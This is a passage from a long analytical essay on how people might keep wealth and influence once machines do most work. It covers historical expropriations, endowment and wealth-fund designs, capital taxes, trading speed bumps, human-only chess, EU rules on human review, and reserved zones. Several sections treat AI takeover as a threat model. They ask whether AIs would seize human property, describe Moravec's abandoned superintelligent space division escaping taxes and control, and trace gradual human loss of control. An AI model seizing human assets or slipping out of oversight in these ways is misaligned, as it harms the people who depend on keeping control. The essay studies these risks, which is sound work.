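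Removal had costs, as Assadi says. The Seminoles of Florida fought it for almost seven years. But the southern tribes lost much of what became the cotton country of Alabama and Mississippi, so it is hard to argue that the takers gained nothing. White Georgians did not conclude that their own farms were next, and the lottery winners held their new land under ordinary Georgia law. This case makes it very hard to rely on the fear of being next as a protection.

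Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest example of profitable total expropriation. He attributes it to an enormous gap in technology, the absence of a shared legal system and the lack of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The last of these is doubtful, because from 1830 the colonial agent George Augustus Robinson travelled among the surviving bands and persuaded many of them to surrender. The governor, George Arthur, later regretted that the colony had not made a treaty at the start. The government sent the survivors to Flinders Island, where most of them died, while settlers' titles again remained secure throughout. The Tasmanians' descendants still live in Tasmania, although Assadi writes that the Tasmanians died out.

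The history of British India supports Assadi's argument more. When British rule ended in 1947, more than 500 princes still governed about two fifths of the territory. The British had annexed several states in the decade before the rebellion of 1857, and afterwards they promised to stop. They seem to have learned that each seizure frightened everyone who still had something to lose. But the princes also kept order and supplied troops, often cheaply, so their survival fits Salib and Goldstein's argument at least as well as Assadi's.

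Independent India had no such use for the princes. It took Hyderabad by force in 1948 and persuaded most of the other princes to give up their states in return for annual payments, which the constitution guaranteed. In 1971 parliament amended the constitution and stopped the payments. India also nationalised large banks and coal mines in those years, which suggests that expropriation can spread, though ordinary Indians mostly kept their houses and farms.

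### Where machines would draw the line

These cases show that a society can rob one group for generations while its other members trust each other's property titles, if everyone can see who belongs to the group and nobody outside it expects to join. White Georgians, for example, knew they would never become Cherokees. Assadi and his critics mainly disagree about whether machines could draw an equally stable line between human property and their own.

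A line based on usefulness would be unstable. New models replace old ones within months, so almost every machine would expect to be on the wrong side soon, and Assadi's argument would fully apply. A line based on skill at coordination would be unstable for the same reason if better coordinators might arrive later. A line between machines and living things is different, because no machine could end up on the wrong side of it. Yudkowsky and Soares's farmer relies on this kind of line, and the weak AIs in Assadi's scheme of weak, medium and strong AIs would have no reason to fear it.

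Assadi's best answer is that machines have no particular reason to fight along the line between humans and machines. Most natural divisions in the world don't lead to war, and alliances might well include people and AIs on both sides. Denying rights to all AIs would make the division more obvious, as slavery did between slaves and free people, and slave revolts sometimes ended in indiscriminate massacres. Brain emulations, which are human in origin and digital in form, would blur the division, as would companies with both human and machine shareholders. This is roughly what Hanson meant by playing down "them" and "us".

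Blurring the line between human and AI owners makes seizing human property more expensive, but still possible. A share register lists its owners, and a machine could quickly separate the people from the AIs. The Cherokees' farms and slaves tied them closely to the southern economy, but Georgia could still identify their land and put it in the lottery.

If governments let AIs own property, how newer AIs treat obsolete ones will be better evidence of how they would treat people than any of these analogies. If obsolete AIs keep their savings after nobody wants their work, people would be one of many groups of idle owners, as Assadi describes. If newer AIs take those savings, or protect them through an agreement that only machines can join, people would have little reason to expect to keep their own.

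## The case for giving people a lasting share of machine wealth at the start

Secure property rights protect only people who own property. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). An endowment would give them something to own before machines take over most of the work. Even if nobody stole or cancelled it, the endowment might be too small to live on permanently, or might not reach everyone.

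### A pension from birth

Moravec came to the idea by considering how lost wages would reduce spending. If robots took over farming and manufacturing, hairdressers and musicians would lose many of their customers. In the extreme case, he wrote, warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. Shareholders would still have money, but he expected everyone else to vote against a life spent serving hereditary owners.

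Moravec proposed extending Social Security, the American state pension. It was already heading for a shortage of workers to support its retirees, so the government would have to top it up from general taxes. Taxes on robot companies could supply a growing share of the money, and the retirement age could gradually fall to birth. Moravec told Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that this went against his "free-market reflexes", but that there was no point in rewarding people for working harder when even their best work was no match for a machine's.

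The plan would reach children whose parents own nothing, and nobody would have to guess which companies would grow rich. Its weakness is that companies can move. Moravec expected communities that taxed too heavily to drive companies away and learn to tax less. Poor countries might gain, since a company that needs no trained workers can settle wherever taxes are low. Moravec wanted international rules to make such companies pay the local population.

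Moravec also expected companies to move large and dangerous projects into space. While the parent company survives, it sells to customers on Earth, pays taxes there and obeys laws written into its software. In a 1995 Wired interview, he said that if the parent went bankrupt and left its research division in space unsupervised, the division would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". It would have no customers on Earth and no reason to pay for people's pensions.

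Bankruptcy law normally hands a failed company's assets to its creditors, so the division would have an owner on paper, but the creditors would still need a way to take control of a factory in the asteroid belt that rewrites its own software. Moravec's partial answer was to oblige law-abiding companies to suppress outlaws, perhaps as part of a planetary defence. That might save lives, but it would not raise any tax. Suppose an abandoned division starts with a millionth of Earth's industrial wealth and grows at 20 per cent a year, continuously compounded, while Earth's industry grows at 10 per cent. The division overtakes Earth after about 138 years. Pensions could rise throughout and still end up a tiny part of the total.

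### Who pays and who receives

Moravec's pension is a yearly payment. James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had proposed in the early 1980s that every citizen own stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Most later designs also either pay people an income or give them something to own.

Under the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a company promises to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large, for instance more than 1 per cent of world output. That is over $1 trillion a year, which no company has ever earned. A company that promises early, when it thinks a windfall unlikely, expects to give up little money. But the clause would pay nothing if twenty companies each earned slightly less than the threshold, or if one company reinvested so heavily that it reported little profit.

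| Design | Who pays | Who receives | When it starts | May recipients sell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension from robot taxes | Automated companies | Every citizen, eventually from birth | As jobs disappear | There is nothing to sell |
| Windfall clause | Companies that have signed | Humanity in general | When profits pass the threshold | There is nothing to sell |
| Public wealth fund | AI companies or taxpayers | Citizens, through the state | When the fund gets its shares | No, the state holds them |
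| Universal basic capital | AI companies or taxpayers | Each citizen, in a personal account | At once, but returns take years | Depends on the rules |
| Shares in resources beyond Earth | Whoever extracts them | Possibly everyone | When extraction begins | Undecided |

Shares in resources beyond Earth could in principle close the gap in Moravec's plan, because people would own the metal that an abandoned division was using, whatever happened to its parent company. Under the Moon Agreement of 1979, the Moon's resources are the common heritage of mankind, and member states are to share the benefits from them fairly. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and an American law of 2015 lets companies keep what they mine in space. Moravec offered a share only to people who left Earth for good. They would give up their pension and their vote in return for a payment large enough to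 set up a home in space.

The designs also differ in how soon they help. In a June 2026 conversation with Patel and Trammell, the economist Alex Imas said that universal basic capital would not help someone who loses a job in six months, whereas a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings, works from the day it becomes law. He still worried about relying on payments alone, because they depend on who is in power. Starting early also makes ownership cheaper. If machine companies grow in value by 20 per cent a year, a fund that waits ten years needs about six times as much money to buy the same stake.

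### What governments and companies have offered

The largest current proposal is a bill from the US senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of the big AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). His justification is quoted in the title of Hale (2026), *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*. In a July survey, 69 per cent of respondents supported making the companies hand over half their stock (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). The fund would be worth about $7 trillion, or some $20,600 for each American. If it paid out 5 per cent a year, everyone would get about $1,000 annually.

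OpenAI has reportedly proposed a smaller gift, donating between 1 and 5 per cent of its shares to start a fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. At the $850 billion valuation in Stan (2026), *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, a 5 per cent stake is worth $125 per American and would pay each about $6 a year. Nobody could live on that unless the company grew several thousandfold or many other companies gave as well. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) suggests a National AI Dividend Fund that would help pay for the machines and share out the returns.

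A government that owns part of OpenAI profits when the company does, which may make it a more lenient regulator. Abdullahi (2026) raises this conflict in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want government stakes as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own weak profits. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership.

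In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that AI companies are very unlike the industries that finance existing funds such as Norway's. This is a serious objection to holding only AI shares. Norway uses its oil income to buy small stakes in thousands of companies abroad, so its pensions would survive a collapse in the oil price. A fund that owned half of each of a few AI companies would lose most of its value if a rival overtook them. Trammell would prefer the government to raise money through a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, and use it to buy shares for everyone.

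Much less has become law. The Trump administration has taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but these stakes pay citizens no income, and in June Stan found no legal mechanism for giving the public shares in AI companies. The nearest thing to universal basic capital is an American law of July 2025 that puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born a US citizen from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and the child normally cannot withdraw it before turning 18. By then it would grow to about $3,400 at 7 per cent a year, or to about $37,000 at 20 per cent compounded continuously. The law gives nothing to adults or to the roughly 96 per cent of the world's people who live outside the United States.

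### A smaller share of a much larger total

Suppose an endowment far more generous than any of these gives people half of all wealth and leaves machines with the other half. All wealth earns 20 per cent a year, continuously compounded. People spend 5 per cent of their wealth each year and machines spend nothing, so people's wealth grows at 15 per cent and the machines' at 20. After t years,

people's share = e^(0.15t) / (e^(0.15t) + e^(0.20t)) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.05t)).

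| Years | People's wealth, compared with the start | People's share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 4.5 times | 38% |
| 25 | 43 times | 22% |
| 50 | 1,808 times | 7.6% |
| 100 | 3.3 million times | 0.7% |

In the formula, how fast people's share falls depends on how much more they spend than machines do, not on the rate of return. If everything earned 10 per cent instead of 20, people would still hold 7.6 per cent after fifty years, but they would be only 12 times richer. If returns fell below 5 per cent, people would get poorer as well as losing share.

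Anyone who cares mainly about living standards has good reason to call this a success. People could spend 1,808 times as much as their grandparents, and machines would have taken nothing from them. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* defends giving AIs property on similar grounds. Even if AIs came to consume half of all resources, people would gain once the economy was more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If AI ownership raised growth by two percentage points a year, that would take about 35 years. The essay proposes taxing large fortunes, whether people or AIs hold them, to deal with any remaining inequality.

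Others would call the same result a loss of control. In Britain, shareholders with more than a quarter of the votes can block a change to a company's constitution. If votes were proportional to wealth, people would lose even that power after 22 years. They could still live very well, but machines could decide what to build and where without asking them. One reader of *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argued that such a peaceful decline need not be bad, because people might come to think AIs deserve a share of the future, much as children do. Another reader challenged this by asking whether he could then have all of the first reader's possessions.

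The disagreement is partly about whether wealth has to carry votes. Founders of several technology companies keep control with a minority of the shares because theirs have extra votes, and the shares in an endowment could have extra votes too. These votes would matter more than another thousandfold rise in income to people who mind losing control, but would hardly matter to people who would be content with comfort.

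A continuing tax could also stop the decline. If machines pay a yearly tax on their wealth and people receive the proceeds, people's share settles at

long-run share = tax rate / people's spending rate.

If people still spend 5 per cent, a tax of 1 per cent holds their share at a fifth in the long run, and a tax of 2.5 per cent holds it at half, whatever share they started with. With the 1 per cent tax, people who began with nothing would own about 18 per cent after fifty years, though they would have to live very frugally at first. That is more than twice as much as people who began with half and received no payments from the tax. So Moravec's yearly payments would eventually leave people with a larger share than a large gift at the start, provided governments can keep collecting the tax.

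### Savers, spenders and people with nothing

Trammell and Patel reach a similar result without treating machines as owners. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, each unit earned less and wages rose. Once robots can supply the hands, this stops happening, and nearly everything eventually belongs to whoever was richest at that point and saved the most afterwards.

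Wealth is very unequal to begin with. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the public shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Housing makes up about half of what the poorer group owns, and Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house near Kansas City will gain much from a boom in robots. Small differences in spending would then widen the gap. If two people start with equal wealth and one spends 1 per cent of it a year while the other spends 5 per cent, the first is about seven times richer after fifty years. People's 7.6 per cent might therefore belong mostly to a few families.

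Imas doubted that such tireless savers would take over, because rich people have usually spent money to win admiration, for instance by funding libraries. Trammell answered that some rich people never tire of accumulating, and that their fortunes have shrunk mainly because they died and left them to heirs or foundations that spent the money. Machines need not die, but they might spend some of their wealth. If they spent 2 per cent a year, people would have 18 per cent after fifty years instead of 7.6.

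Trammell and Patel recommend a steep, worldwide tax on capital, especially on inheritances, and perhaps a payment to every baby. A single country would struggle to collect the tax because, when one of two similar countries raises its rate, investors can send all their new investment to the other. If the return on capital is 5 per cent, the low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much capital as the other. If the return is 100 per cent, it needs at most a year. Capital might also move to international waters or space, where Moravec's abandoned divisions would already be.

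Countries that own little would be in the same position as people who own little. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing machinery for their underused workers, and Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working once machines need no workers. Trammell advises countries such as Nigeria to buy into the world's AI companies soon, through a state fund or subsidies that help citizens buy shares, without giving up on education in case AI develops slowly.

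### Owning the right things

All these calculations assume that people earn the same return as machines. Millidge doubts that they will, because Europe's landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, and still lost their dominance within a century or two. Factories and railways were a new kind of capital, and much of the growth went to new firms whose founders needed little outside money. Some readers replied that the heirs of noble families are still rich on average. Others pointed out that this average leaves out the families that lost their titles and estates to revolutions and land reforms.

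People today can nearly buy a fund that holds a little of everything, which the aristocrats could not. Trammell estimated that, excluding very small firms, private companies make up well under 20 per cent of the value of American firms, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public before long. But missing even a few of the fastest-growing companies would be costly. If people earned 15 per cent a year while machines earned 20, people's share after fifty years would be 0.7 per cent instead of 7.6, though they would still be about 150 times richer.

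Imas compared two ways the gains from AI might spread. Electricity enriched the companies that used it much more than those that generated it, whereas social media mostly enriched the platforms. If AI turns out like electricity, a fund that owns shares across the whole economy will do well, and owning half of OpenAI would be a poor substitute.

Other critics think Trammell and Patel's future will never arrive. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson found it odd that AI could become so capable yet remain under human control and the property laws of 2025. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* quotes him with approval and adds that voters would force redistribution long before the rich owned everything, because they already elect populists in much better times. Voter pressure is a reason to expect some endowment, but not a large enough one. Voters who want relief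 from this year's layoffs may well choose immediate payments over shares that take decades to grow.

### Rules against selling

Albus's scheme let people squander their shares, and Moravec noted that those who did could work for others. They won't have that option once the jobs are gone. Trammell and Patel warn that in an automated economy, people who squandered their wealth could never recover, and neither could their heirs. They suggest that the law might have to limit how fast people spend what they own.

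Two cases from the last century support some limit on selling. In 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen a voucher that could be sold or exchanged for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply because inflation was destroying their savings and they needed cash. In 1971 the US Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by giving them shares in new corporations, which received about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion. Owners could not sell their shares for twenty years, and Congress later extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. Alaska Natives still own these corporations. But people born after 1971 got no shares unless they inherited some or their corporation chose to issue more, so a ban on selling does not by itself provide for later generations.

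A ban on selling also means people must keep whatever they first received, which might be shares in a company that fails. A public fund can avoid this by letting its managers trade while citizens keep a claim they cannot sell. But nobody can then cash in their claim to start a business or pay for an operation.

A ban on selling would also fail to preserve people's share if they spent all their dividends. In the example, their wealth would stay the same while the machines' grew at 20 per cent a year, and after fifty years people would own about one part in 22,000. Keeping a larger share would require forcing people to reinvest, which most would probably resent more than a ban on selling.

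### Land and other things in fixed supply

Being 1,808 times richer helps only if prices don't rise as fast. In the same fifty years total wealth grows about 11,900-fold, and if the price of land rises at the same rate, people's wealth buys only about 15 per cent of the land it would have bought at the start. If rents also rise at that rate, a household that owns no land and starts out spending a fifth of its budget on rent will be spending all of it on rent after about 44 years, even though it could by then buy over 700 times as much of anything whose price had not changed.

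Whether rents would rise like this depends on what land machines would need. Trammell and Patel report that land and other natural resources earn about 5 per cent of world income, and that this share shows little sign of growing. But even if the share stays the same, average rents will grow as fast as world income. Living space might still cost much less than the average, since the price of a typical American house already buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. That land could also become expensive, though, if it were wanted for solar panels.

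Giving people land as well as shares would protect them better. If natural resources earned 5 per cent of world income, and people collectively owned all of them and never sold them, they could spend the entire rent every year and still receive 5 per cent of world income for as long as that proportion held. In the earlier example, people who start with half of everything fall below 5 per cent after 59 years. Trammell and Patel reject a land tax as a cure for inequality because it can never raise more than the land earns. That objection holds while land earns so little, but they also expect resources to earn nearly all income eventually, if factories and solar panels fill the world. Land would then be worth far more to people than shares in the companies that rent it.

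## The case for slowing machines or reserving decisions and places for people

Augmentation, secure property and endowments would all leave machines free to work as fast as they can. Another approach is to change the rules of competition by making everyone wait, keeping machines out, or requiring a person to make certain decisions. Share trading, chess and European law already have rules like these, so there is some evidence about when they work.

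### Taking the reward out of speed

Most stock exchanges handle orders one at a time as they arrive, so a lead of a millionth of a second can be worth money. Suppose a trader is offering a share on one exchange for $10.00, and a large purchase elsewhere lifts the price to $10.05. The trader wants to withdraw the offer before faster firms accept it. Whoever's message arrives first gains or saves five cents.

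Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. They studied 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, including the failed orders of firms that came too late, which ordinary trading records leave out (NBER, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*). They found about one race a minute in each of the hundred largest shares, and these races made up about a fifth of all trading. The typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light, long enough for at least 20,000 such races in a row.

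Six firms accounted for over 80 per cent of the wins and losses in these races. The average race was worth only about half the smallest permitted price step. The races cost investors roughly $5 on a trade of $100,000, but about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending them would reduce the cost of trading immediately by 17 per cent.

The American exchange IEX tries to prevent the races by slowing everyone down. Its co-founder Brad Katsuyama told Marketplace (2018) that the exchange put a box with 38.5 miles of coiled cable between itself and its customers. The coil delays each message by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second), about a thousandth of the length of a blink, according to Bollerman's *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren't Aware Of*.

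The delay works because IEX itself doesn't wait. If everyone waited equally, the fastest firm would still come out of the coil first. IEX receives prices from other exchanges over lines without the coil, and customers can ask it to adjust their orders' prices as the market moves. Suppose the price jumps from $10.00 to $10.05, and a fast firm sends IEX an order to buy at $10.00. While that order is in the coil, IEX learns of the change and moves these customers' offers to $10.05, so the firm can't buy from them at the old price. Customers who set a fixed price get much less protection, because their cancellation messages also have to pass through the coil.

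Zhu (2022) found that IEX's delay improved trading conditions most for volatile shares, whose prices go out of date fastest. NYSE American, a smaller exchange owned by the New York Stock Exchange, introduced a very similar delay in 2017, but a few differences in design gave it a very different effect. Who is exempt from a delay therefore seems to matter more than how long it is.

Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose a more thorough change. An exchange would collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then hold an auction in which everyone trades at a single price. Orders that arrive during the same interval count as simultaneous. A faster trader then gains only if news arrives so late that slower ones miss the auction. If news comes at random times,

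share of news on which speed helps = head start / time between auctions.

If auctions are held every tenth of a second, a head start of 100 microseconds helps with only one piece of news in a thousand. Even then, two equally fast firms wanting the $10.00 share must bid against each other, so most of the five cents goes to the seller. Budish, Cramton and Shim also told American regulators that batching would probably make very brief crashes less common.

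A tenth of a second is still far too short for a person. But suppose someone needs ten minutes to read a news item that a machine reads in one second. With one auction a day, the machine's head start would help it with only about 0.7 per cent of the news. Slow enough auctions could therefore remove nearly all of a machine's speed advantage, though it might still understand the news better.

No exchange has gone nearly that far for ordinary trading. IEX handles only a few per cent of American share trading, and Taiwan's stock exchange, which had long matched orders in batches every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020. The delays have not brought back human traders either. They protect investors with slower computers from those with faster ones, which is much easier than protecting people from computers in general.

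### Chess without machines

Chess organisers exclude machines altogether. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who according to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) came away convinced that it had an "alien intelligence". Today's best programs rate roughly 800 points above the best human, although the comparison is loose because the two rarely play each other. The rating formula is

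expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)),

which gives the human about one point from a hundred games.

Yet human chess is more popular than ever, and the website Chess.com has more than 200 million registered accounts. Spectators want to see what people can do under pressure, and nobody outside the game suffers if a grandmaster misses the best move. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, the main federation allows them to consult programs, and as a result nearly all games at the top now end in draws.

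Keeping machines out of chess takes constant work. At major tournaments, officials search players with metal detectors and forbid phones. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis was caught using a phone in a toilet at a tournament in France, and the world chess federation took away his title and banned him for six years. After Magnus Carlsen lost to Hans Niemann in St. Louis in 2022 and withdrew, the organisers began broadcasting the moves 15 minutes late so that an accomplice outside could not send help in time. The federation later found no evidence that Niemann had cheated in that game, but the suspicion had already led to a $100 million lawsuit.

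One bit of help, such as a buzz that means "there is something to find here", could decide a chess game between grandmasters. Online, where nobody can search the players, sites compare their moves with a program's choices. This comparison catches people who copy move after move, but someone who cheats once a game is hard to detect. Chess.com closes hundreds of accounts a day for cheating. A stricter test would accuse more honest players. If it wrongly flagged one in 100,000, a site that tested ten million people would accuse 100 innocent ones.

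Like the human poet, professional players also need sponsors and subscribers with money to spend, which a ban on machines can't provide.

### A right to a human decision

Some laws reserve decisions for people because of what is at stake for the person affected. Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to have machines alone make decisions that seriously affect them, such as refusing a bank loan without any employee looking at the application. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists exceptions for decisions that are based on explicit consent, needed to perform a contract, or authorised by law. Where the basis is consent or a contract, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the outcome.

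A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2023 the EU's highest court made this harder by ruling that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that lenders rely on heavily.

The article may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the prohibition with a conditional permission and letting companies automate a contract decision even if a person could make it just as well. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warned that human intervention could become a formality in hiring, credit and access to services. In March, EDRi (*The Digital Omnibus*, 2026) welcomed a first compromise between the member states that dropped the change. But a May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the national governments, partly restored it. The draft kept the wording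 of a right, but its explanation allows a company to leave a decision to a machine even if a human could also make it.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on the whole package in October (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Final talks cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position, which it should do in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The original Article 22 stays in force until the two sides agree.

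The EU's AI Act puts duties on the makers of machines as well as on their users. Makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing, must design them so that a person can understand, override and stop them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Out-Law's *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* describes a delay that covers human oversight. The amendment delaying them took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Lawmakers had a fair reason for the delay, since they wanted companies to have technical standards first, but it means that no company has yet had to obey the oversight rules.

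### Whether reviewers decide or approve

Two cases give some reason to doubt that a human reviewer changes much. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could overrule the program but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and described its software as a simple check of billing codes.

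A low rate of disagreement could also mean that the machine is usually right, so experiments with deliberate errors are more informative. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The radiologists could see each image and were free to ignore the suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

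Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported better results in 2020 from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a fault had made a program display some wrong risk scores. Staff followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones. They had spoken to the callers and could look up a family's history, so they knew things the displayed score did not reflect. Human review seems to work best when the reviewer has separate information and enough time to use it.

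Giving people enough time to review decisions becomes very expensive when machines make most of them. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI agents around the clock, and each makes one decision an hour. That is 240,000 decisions a day. If each review takes five minutes, the company needs 20,000 hours of review, or 2,500 eight-hour shifts, every day. Allowing for weekends and holidays off, it would have to employ more than 4,000 reviewers. If it staffed only 100 shifts a day, reviewers would have 12 seconds for each decision. That is hardly enough time to read a page, though it is ten times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly took.

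Companies can reduce this cost by reviewing fewer decisions. If 2 per cent of the people affected ask for a human, as Article 22 lets many of them do, the reviews take only 50 shifts a day. This helps people who know that something has gone wrong, but someone who doesn't know that a machine ranked their application last may never think to ask. Random checks can find errors that nobody complains about. A company that checks one decision in a hundred needs 25 shifts a day, and has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example of a fault that has affected 300 people. Someone must still trace the other people affected and put things right for them.

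With either method, people audit a process that machines run but don't control each decision, and this may be the most that review can offer at this scale. If the agents become ten times faster, even the random checks will need 250 shifts a day, unless machines do some of the checking.

### Places kept for people

A reserved place would exclude machines from everything within its borders. The physicist Max Tegmark describes several versions in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In his "libertarian utopia", Earth has machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones. The human-only zones ban enhanced people as well as machines that match or exceed human intelligence, and life there resembles life today with less poverty and disease. In another version, a benevolent machine rules the world and divides it into sectors for different tastes, such as art, religion or traditional living. People may move between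 sectors but cannot replace the ruler. A place that keeps people safe might also confine them. Tegmark describes a "zookeeper" that keeps some humans alive much as people keep animals. Moravec likewise thought that people might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets, according to The Futurist.

The zones in the libertarian version rest on property rights, so they are only as secure as human property in general. They also need a policy on trade. If a zone imports machine-made furniture at a hundredth of the local price, its carpenters still have to compete with machines outside the zone. If it bans these imports, and perhaps machine-made medicines too, its residents give up more each year as the outside world improves. Some would accept this, as the Amish accept life without cars, but parents might leave to get treatment for a sick child.

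Governments already reserve some places for small groups of people. India forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants reject contact. The rule has held for decades, partly because the island contains little that outsiders want. Brazil recognised a territory for the Yanomami people in 1992, but the land contains gold, and by 2022 an estimated 20,000 illegal miners were working there. The government sent forces to remove them in 2023. Both peoples depend on a much stronger state to keep others out, which is far harder when their land contains something valuable.

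Machines would have less reason to want what Earth contains if they could go elsewhere. Machines that had spread through the solar system could leave the whole planet to people and give up almost nothing, because Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. While machines are confined to Earth, however, every human-only zone takes up land and energy that they could use. People would therefore first need a preserve long before machines could most easily spare the resources for it.

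### Extending the rules to an economy or an army

Rules work best when a referee can detect breaches and has the power to enforce the rules, and when the activity loses little by being slow. IEX's *Behind the Trade* (2021) presents the exchange as a "fair referee".

| Rule | Who enforces it | How visible a breach is | What slowness costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX's delay | The exchange | Orders can't avoid the coil | Almost nothing |
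| Human-only chess | Arbiters and websites | Fairly visible in a hall, much less so online | Nothing |
| Human review | Regulators and courts | An inattentive reviewer is hard to spot | Staff and waiting time |
| Human-only zone | Whoever guards the border | Robots are visible, but machine-written advice is not | More each year |

A government can enforce rules on the economy within its own borders, but how easily it can detect violations depends on what it tries to limit. A ban on machine-written reports would be almost impossible to enforce, because anyone can retype a text and sign it. A limit on large data centres is easier to enforce, because they need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, but it would also slow useful and harmless work.

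A bigger problem with reserving work for people is the delay. Sixty-four copies of Claude translated a program in 11 days, and a rule reserving the job for people would have made its users wait perhaps a year. In medicine, patients could die during the delay. Germany's Sunday closing law shows that a society can choose to give up some commercial speed. An open shop is easy to spot, and no shop loses much when its neighbours are closed too. But online shops, including some abroad, still take orders on Sundays, and foreign firms using machines could likewise take business from slower firms at home.

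A ban on machines would do much less harm in elections, jury trials and parliamentary votes. People already expect these to take days or months, and much of their value comes from who takes part. Reserving them for people would create few jobs, but it would protect some of the public's political influence, which wages and endowments do not guarantee. But voters and jurors could still become like the Polish clerks if they got all their information from the machines they were supposed to control.

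Slowing machines down is especially hard in war. No authority can enforce a limit on the great powers, and the side that waits for human approval may lose the battle. Compliance is also hard to verify, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight.

Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. Neither country can inspect the other's software, so neither could easily detect a breach. But both have missile submarines that could retaliate hours or days after an attack, which gives their leaders less reason to hand the decision to a machine. A commander facing a thousand drones three minutes away does not have that much time.

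## The case for a single authority that limits competition

Without an authority above the great powers, a country that taxes its machines heavily or keeps work for people must expect to fall behind any rival that does neither. Bostrom argues that only a single world authority, which he calls a singleton, could solve this problem. His argument begins with how competition would eventually affect minds, including human ones.

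### What competition could remove

Bostrom wanted to weaken the comfortable belief that evolution, which produced creatures that think and love, will keep producing things of value. Both of his scenarios start with brain emulations that can copy themselves.

In the first, emulations hand over more and more of their thinking. An emulated accountant rents an arithmetic module instead of doing sums, then a language module to write letters, and finally an "executive" module to manage its life. Each step makes it more productive, and emulations that prefer to do these things themselves gradually fall behind. Eventually there may be no whole minds left, only modules trading with one another. If none of the modules is conscious, nobody is there to enjoy the economy's immense wealth. Bostrom objects to the absence of conscious beings, not to minds made of silicon.

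This may never happen, because modules might work well only alongside others they have trained with. Something like a whole human mind could then remain the most efficient unit, but Bostrom sees no compelling reason to count on that.

In Bostrom's second scenario, the minds stay conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work, because any that took time for jokes or friendship would fall behind rivals that kept working. Bostrom doubts that the evolutionary pressures that gave people art and dancing would preserve such activities. A common theory is that these displays advertise qualities that are hard to see, as a peacock's tail advertises health. But emulations that reproduce by copying have no mates to impress, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly instead of relying on displays.

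He also thinks present comfort is a poor guide to the future. Incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations. Populations have grown slowly because people mature slowly and mostly don't want as many children as possible. Emulations could double their numbers in days, and income per mind would then fall until another copy could barely pay for itself.

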